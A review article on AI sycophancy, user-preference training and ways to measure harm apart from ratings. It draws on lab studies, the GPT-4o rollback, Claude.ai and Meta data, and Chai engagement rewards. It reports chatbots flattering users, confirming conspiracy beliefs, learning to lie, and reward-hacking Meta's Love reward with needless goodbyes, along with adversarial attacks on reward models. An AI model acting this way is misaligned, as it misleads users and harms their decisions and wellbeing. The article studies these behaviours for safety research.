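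Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Their 1,510 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to share with a stranger or how much tax a person owes. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean opposite ways should end up further apart.

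The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that such a chatbot would drive people apart. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

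These decisions differ from a quarrel in ways that probably favoured the chatbot. People's self-respect is less likely to depend on a tax estimate. The suggested opening message also set out the problem fairly, while someone describing a quarrel gives the chatbot only one side. And general knowledge is enough to correct a tax calculation, but not to work out what the other person in a quarrel would have said. Still, AI doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement on objective tasks. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, found that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look only for confirmation in a classic reasoning task.

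The experiments are more consistent about which part of a sycophantic answer causes the harm. Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to a one-sided choice of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. In the quarrel experiments, a warm tone had no effect on judgement. A chatbot might therefore keep much of what people enjoy while giving them opposing arguments, though none of these studies tested this combination directly.

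### How much flattery people want

Ibrahim and colleagues tested which chatbot people would choose after trying several, which ratings from people who saw only one can't show. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

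Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem. Those who talked to a validating chatbot enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to a challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A popular chatbot without special instructions had much the same effects as the validating one. Its users missed a benefit that the less-liked chatbot would have given them, which is a weaker kind of harm than a damaged relationship.

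People's preference for flattery also has a limit. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The chatbot was more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models the researchers tested, so the result suggests that people don't want more flattery than companies already supply, but it doesn't show that they would welcome less.

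Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a similar limit for friendliness. They studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user. By adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of a Llama model, they could set this behaviour anywhere from −1, which produced a cold and formal chatbot, to +1, which produced an intensely friendly one. People found the chatbot most engaging at about 0.5 and liked it less at 1. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28.

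If liking peaks at a moderate level, training on approval should make a cold model warmer but need not make it extremely flattering. That is somewhat reassuring about the average user. But some people may want much more than the average, and Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users showed that a model can learn to treat a susceptible minority differently. Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment to the chatbot was strongest at the moderate level.

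### Weeks of use

Preference signals usually record a reaction to a single answer or conversation, and that reaction may not last. In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people value friendliness.

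Participants' attachment to the chatbots grew while their liking for them faded. Users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Across all versions, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces this pattern in one additional person for every 23 users, although the statistical evidence for that figure is modest.

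Yet the trial found no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness or social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the four weeks must have been very small. The attachment would be harmful if it later left users less time for sleep or friends, but the trial didn't show this.

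Kirk and colleagues found a clearer example of people liking conversations that served them slightly worse. They assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot about emotional matters and others to discuss politics with it. The emotional conversations were more likeable at first, but after a month the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so its members may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

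Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people over three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, on topics the researchers chose because uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

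The drop in satisfaction is a harm people experienced rather than an intention, but it was small and came from one of the study's exploratory measures. Sycophancy did not worsen people's mood or reduce the time they spent with others, their sense that others understood them, or their willingness to admit they might be wrong. Turning to a chatbot could still harm people if it replaces something better. In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, summarised in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, a chatbot designed to be supportive did not match the benefits of a human peer.

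The harm from flattering advice depends partly on whether people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed it even when the stakes were high.

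Straight after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had talked about hobbies, and at the follow-up there was no difference. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. The trial did not compare flattering with frank advice, so it provides little evidence about sycophancy itself. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful messages, about 0.09% of what the model wrote. The trial does show that people act on a chatbot's advice readily enough for bad advice to matter.

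Two to four weeks is long enough to detect a change in mood, but a neglected friendship can take much longer to break down. Trials of this size also can't detect a severe harm that affects one user in many thousands. The null results are therefore evidence against large, common effects on well-being within a month. They don't rule out slower damage or harm to people in crisis, whom the trials did not set out to recruit.

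### Whether the preference would survive knowing

Users may prefer a harmful answer because they don't know it harms them. They may also prefer it knowingly, as when someone who wants comfort after a bad day accepts that a flattering chatbot is a poor judge of the facts. These cases call for different remedies, since better information would correct only the first.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, some saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fullest warning added that such agreement had been shown to damage relationships and well-being.

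Telling people the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A general warning about harm left most of the chatbot's appeal intact. The fullest warning lowered people's intention to return by 0.11 standard deviations, and the shorter one by 0.15. Trust fell by similar amounts, but people still felt just as understood and cared for.

Neither warning reliably made people less sure that they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship. For the fullest warning, the margin of error allows at most a very small gain in willingness to repair the relationship. The result for how sure people were is less conclusive, because the plausible range includes a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting.

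People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, by 2.32 standard deviations. But recognising an agreeable manner doesn't seem to make people distrust what a chatbot says. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, and those in the quarrel experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest".

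A warning that a chatbot may mislead people is also much weaker than evidence that it has misled the person using it. Buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment got such evidence when they learned how their purchases had turned out, and they then stopped approving of the misleading chatbot. A shopper can check a product against its description, but someone who never apologises to a friend may see the friend's silence as proof that the chatbot was right. None of the trials with personal conflicts showed participants how the advice had harmed them and then asked which chatbot they would choose.

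## Evidence from deployed systems

Deployed chatbots serve hundreds of millions of people, who bring their own problems and may keep returning for months, so company records can reveal harms too rare or too slow for a trial to detect. The records also show what companies do when users like a model and its testers don't. But they seldom establish what caused a harm, because developers change several parts of a model at once, users decide how much to use it and whether to rate it, and a company rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended.

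### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with an updated version that it later described as "noticeably more sycophantic". Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It told someone who jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the plan had potential. The cereal example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

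By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach a great many people.

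The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal measured.

A moderate change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that in the muscle-and-fat example the primary reward scores correction 0.5 above agreement, while a thumbs reward scores agreement 1.0 above correction. Training at $\beta = 4$ on the primary reward alone lowers agreement from 30% to 5%. If the thumbs reward gets 20% of the weight, agreement falls only to 16%. If it gets 40%, agreement rises to 39%, even though the primary reward is unchanged and still has 60% of the weight. OpenAI has not published its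 actual weights and scores.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its automated tests generally gave good results, and so did an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users react to different versions of a product. No release test tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but didn't ask its expert testers to look for it. Some of them still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

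Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more detailed account. Engineers had made many candidate versions, picked the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. HH became the April update, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language.

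If this account is right, user preference shaped the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a criterion for choosing between finished models. Releasing the candidate that users like best is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, and it can favour sycophancy even if training uses no thumbs-up or thumbs-down data.

Approval in the A/B test did not predict the public reaction. ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained of absurd flattery. They may have been a minority who disliked what most people enjoyed. Alternatively, people may enjoy a single compliment and notice the pattern only after many, or after comparing their answers with other people's online. OpenAI hasn't published data that would show which explanation is right, but it acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

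### Which change was responsible

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. To measure the contribution of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would need to run an ablation, retraining the model without that reward and keeping everything else the same. Separating the effects of just three changes and their interactions would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI has published no such experiment. The rollback removed all the changes together, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of any one of them.

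In their newspaper account, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams may have had good internal evidence for this, but none of it is public. OpenAI's own explanation was less definite, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company was even less sure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, so memory is a plausible contributor.

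GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the April update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. One of those updates was GG, the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored.

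OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in April, so that reward does not explain GG's behaviour. Other preference training may have contributed. So may the choice between candidate versions, because the rate at which users returned had become an important measure within the company by April. Training that did not reward approval could also be a cause, as it partly was in the open models that Yang and colleagues studied. The April episode is therefore good evidence that a company can release a more sycophantic model because users like it, but weaker evidence that thumbs data made the model sycophantic.

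### Reports of harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for less than a week, so it can't by itself explain crises that built up over weeks or months. These cases concern GPT-4o more generally, and they don't show how many of the crises would have happened without a chatbot.

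One of those who died, a teenager in California, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Safeguards could fail this way even in a model never trained on users' ratings.

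Lawsuits make stronger claims about cause, but these remain allegations until a court tests them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026, along with five private complaints. The eight states used the same lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, so their suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. Whether the law can hold the developer responsible is still an open question, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* makes clear.

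In a case similar to the blood pressure tablets example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They say she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Even if a court accepted it, the role of preference training would remain unclear. A model can go along with a dangerous plan because its training rewarded agreement, because it gets the medicine wrong or because a safeguard fails.

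Statistics on all of a company's users don't rely on a few striking cases, but they usually lack a comparison group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Some of them would have shown the same signs without using a chatbot, and the estimate doesn't show how many.

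OpenAI's earlier research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has a related weakness. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

A randomised experiment could distinguish these possibilities, but only if it were very large. Suppose a severe crisis affects 1 user in 10,000 over a few months, and a more sycophantic model raises that to 1.5 in 10,000. A study would need nearly 800,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can't recruit that many volunteers, but a company that already runs A/B tests could include that many users, provided it recorded crises as well as approval and could justify the risk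 to them.

### What Claude users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues had direct evidence of how users rate conversations that may harm them. They tested Anthropic's reward model and also searched real conversations on Claude.ai for the same three kinds of disempowerment, which affect users' beliefs, value judgments and actions. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote complete messages for users to send to their romantic partners, and users seemed to send them unchanged.

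The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly valued or did next, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning how likely a conversation was to disempower the user. A Claude model rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a rather lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs alone would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

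The researchers also compared thumbs-up rates in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall baseline. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it does not arise simply because people give more thumbs up when they discuss relationships than when they debug software.

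The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had occurred. Users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still rated their conversations above the baseline. Ratings fell well below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things".

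Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised distorted actions and judgments by expressions of regret, and a user who regrets following advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. They recognised false beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which are almost compliments. The ratings still show that a false belief can leave a user satisfied, in which case that user's feedback will never correct the model. The low ratings for regretted actions also cover only users who expressed regret in the same conversation, so someone who gave a thumbs up, followed the advice and regretted it a week later would still count as satisfied.

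Sharma and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude that people prefer disempowering answers. Users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up may not refer to the disempowering part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Someone who asks for help with a break-up message may be pleased because Claude wrote it well, and might have been just as pleased if Claude had first asked what they wanted to say. People who give ratings may also differ from other users, and Anthropic notes that they tend to rate conversations that were notably good or bad.

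Thumbs ratings can't be relied on to train disempowerment away. If users noticed and disliked it, these conversations should have received worse ratings than others, and they did not. It is less certain whether training on the ratings would make disempowerment more common, because that depends on how users would rate the other answers Claude might have given, which these records don't contain. Anthropic's own reward model was roughly neutral towards such answers in the best-of-N test, so a finished reward model doesn't necessarily have the same bias as raw user ratings.

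Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models but continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have left people with fewer simple failures to complain about, so that other conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not attribute the trend to any one of these causes.

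### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

The strongest causal evidence from a deployed system comes from an experiment at Meta, because Han and colleagues changed only the weight on a user-feedback reward and randomly assigned users to the resulting models. They trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's AI assistant to predict whether a reply would receive a heart-shaped Love reaction. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, but set the weight on the Love reward to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

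| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The Love reward increased Love reactions by 28%. Only about 1 reply in 1,000 received one to begin with, so this means about 280 more per million prompts. The margin of error runs from about 19% to 37%, and from 1% to 19% for the smaller weight. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as if it came from a different person, although one user can send many Love reactions.

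The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also learned to say goodbye. People often send a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user showed no sign of leaving. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising the score through a superficial feature instead of a better answer.

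The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they probably explain little of the gain. If each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The warmer tone more likely explains most of the rest. Whether that is a fault depends on what the warmer replies said. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or check whether the models agreed with false claims more often, but they did find that their Love reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage cheerful but false replies.

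Helpfulness fell as the weight on the Love reward rose. Han and colleagues report a 16% fall at the larger weight, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a drop of 0.25 means that the paid annotators whose judgments the helpfulness score reflects would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. This result shows that annotator feedback and user feedback conflicted, but it doesn't show which served users better.

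The evidence of harm is weaker. Unsafe answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points with the smaller weight and did not rise further when the weight tripled. Han and colleagues give no margin of error for these rates, so the rise could be partly chance. But they found that the Love and safety rewards tended to conflict in training, which makes a real decline in safety plausible. The safety test used adversarial prompts, and nobody followed the users to see whether the more cheerful assistant affected their decisions.

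### Chai's engagement rewards

Two years earlier, the companion app Chai had used engagement as a reward on a large scale. Its users chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on data from the app. Separate models predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, accept a reply without asking for a new one, or do both. The app then generated four candidate replies and sent the one that a reward model scored highest (best-of-N with N = 4), without retraining the chatbot.

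With their most effective reward model, conversations became up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test, the company gave each reward model its own group of new users and compared them with users of the plain chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
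| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. Users may keep typing because a conversation is absorbing or because the chatbot has not yet given them what they want, and the message count doesn't show which. Unrelated factors also affected conversation length, which fell by 3% when the researchers delayed every reply by one second. The manuscript still has placeholders for some results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

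Irvine and colleagues reported no harm metric. They aimed to entertain, and they took longer conversations and returning users as evidence of success. That is often reasonable for a story or a game. But the same figures would also improve if a lonely user came to depend on a character, and the study had no measure to distinguish dependence from enjoyment.

### Evidence from recommender systems

Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for many years, so they have longer experience with this problem. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for people with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said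 that these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what people said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a 2020 New York Times report by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, describes how Facebook surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model to predict these ratings and moved posts it predicted users would rate bad lower in people's feeds. Objectionable content became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and approved a weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in place and did not reduce visits.

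The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a ranking system can only choose among posts that people have already written, whereas a chatbot trained on approval can learn to write something new for each user. But unlike the GPT-4o, Claude.ai and Chai records, Facebook's tests measured both engagement and a judgment of harm in the same experiment. They showed the company how many visits it would lose by demoting harmful posts more strongly.

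## The argument for measuring harm independently of preference

Facebook could weigh engagement against harm because it measured both. A chatbot developer needs a second measurement too, and the cheapest place to get one is from the people who already rate its answers. The argument against doing so has four steps:

1. Ratings are wrong about harm in a patterned way, because some kinds of harmful answer reliably please the people who rate them.
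2. Optimisation finds the pattern. Training or selecting on ratings makes the overrated kinds of answer more common.
3. A harm metric learned from the same raters tends to miss the same answers, since whatever won the raters over also made the answer look safe to them.
4. The metric therefore misses most among the answers that optimisation favours, which is where developers most need it.

The proposed remedy is an adversarial harm metric. Developers build it from a source other than the ratings and use it to search for harmful outputs that people like.

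Researchers defend different parts of this argument. Shapira and colleagues argue that raters' bias enters the reward and that optimisation amplifies it, which they see as a reason to draw supervision from explicit rules or other models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) provides much of the theory of shared errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that raters generally reward flattery, and propose collecting and balancing preference data more carefully. Liang and colleagues want people to rate answers after seeing the consequences. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the other people affected veto an answer.

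### Errors that fall in the same place

It matters which harmful outputs a metric misses. Suppose a chatbot can produce 1,000 harmful outputs, and two harm metrics each miss 100 of them. The first metric's misses are random. The second was trained on judgments from the people who rate the outputs, and its misses cluster among the outputs those people like best.

| Harmful outputs missed | Random misses | Misses shared with raters |
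|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 best-liked | 5 | 40 |
| Among the other 950 | 95 | 60 |
| **All 1,000** | 100 | 100 |

Both metrics catch 90% of a random sample of harmful outputs, so a developer would have no reason to prefer either. Outside the 50 best-liked harmful outputs, the metric that shares the raters' errors does slightly better, missing 6% instead of 10%. But it misses 40 of those 50, and best-of-N and RLHF push the chatbot towards the best-liked outputs. A cruder metric that missed 20% of harmful outputs at random would miss only about 10 of the 50.

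The independence that matters here is a property of the mistakes:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{harmful and well liked}) \approx P(\text{miss} \mid \text{harmful})$$

A metric can meet this condition and still correlate with ratings. If people dislike most harmful answers, a good harm metric will often match their ratings. A different source also does not guarantee independence, since a doctor and a patient may both trust the same outdated advice.

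Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from attempts to correct a reward model's errors by averaging the scores of several models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that these ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pre-training onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

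Afrin and Shihab explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent of one another, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

Adding judges reduces the individual errors but not the shared one. Disagreement between judges reflects only the individual errors, so the judges can all agree and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error. If every judge overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if flattering answers were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as an observed outcome or a checkable fact.

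*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models were so correlated that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this distorts grading, because a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake. Checking whether models contradict themselves can reveal some shared errors without correct labels, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses errors that all the models hold consistently.

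These studies compare judges of quality or correctness with one another. They show that the mechanism is real, but not how closely a harm metric learned from raters would copy the raters' blind spots. The nearest human evidence is Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, where people accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained, even though they were asked for accuracy instead of approval. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who judged harm less consistently also rated content as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65), and that removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent labelling therefore made content look safer, though the study doesn't show that the affected content was also the best liked.

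### Independence, search and the power to overrule

An independent metric can still fail if it is not applied to the right outputs. When Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to lie, their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Those benchmarks were independent of the users' ratings, but they did not test the situations in which training had rewarded lying.

Search can also happen without much independence. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. Its reward was

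$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$, the score from the model under attack, stayed above that of a typical answer. The method fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time, with answers that had no punctuation, for instance, or random text in the middle. The team then added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as rejected examples. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

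In the controlled tests, the two reward models had learned from the same data in a different order. The search looks for answers that the models score differently, so it isn't rewarded for finding an answer that both overrate. Random text in the middle of a sentence is an easy case because people dislike it too. If both models learned from raters who enjoy validation, the search would probably miss an answer that congratulates a user on stopping their blood pressure tablets. An adversarial harm metric would replace $-R_2$ with a harm score based on a separate source, such as clinical guidance on when patients can safely stop taking them.

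Measuring harm independently does not ensure that anyone acts on the result. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts, independent of users' ratings, about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. Giving a harm measure the power to block outputs is no better. With that power, the clustered metric in the invented example would stop 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs but still pass 40 of the 50 that people like best.

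### What ratings already reveal

One objection is that people often know when an answer has harmed them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude.ai users gave low ratings to conversations that had led them to do things they regretted. The raters in Anthropic's early data also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. Users know things about their own lives that no classifier does, such as what their doctor told them last week. Ignoring this information would make a harm metric worse.

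The human study by Liang and colleagues suggests that people's immediate satisfaction was a fair guide to how well they had done until a chatbot learned to raise it without helping them do better. Satisfaction straight after the conversation was significantly correlated with how well people had actually done if they had used the chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, but not if they had used the one trained on immediate ratings. Both groups knew equally little about the outcome when they gave this rating. The study was small, with ten shopping scenarios, and the absence of a significant correlation doesn't prove that there was none.

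This supports keeping ratings, especially complaints, as evidence of harm, but not relying on them alone after a model has been trained to optimise them, because the remaining errors are then the ones users don't notice.

### Whose idea of harm

To measure harm independently of preference, someone has to decide what is bad for people, and that decision depends on who makes it. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety, most annotators judged the harm to themselves to be less than the harm to others, and they had different people in mind when they judged harm to others. Safety tasks rarely specify whose harm the annotator should assess. Even a technical step such as removing inconsistent annotators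 can reverse many verdicts, so developers who do this are also choosing whose standards count.

Researchers worried about the same chatbots also disagree about what counts as harm. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, include the loss of skills among the harms that momentary ratings overlook. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on but whose expertise gradually eroded. Sharma and colleagues don't regard losing a skill as disempowering in itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing they need to live by their own values. They also warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower the user, however good its intentions. A metric that penalised every answer that spared the user some thinking would favour one side of this dispute.

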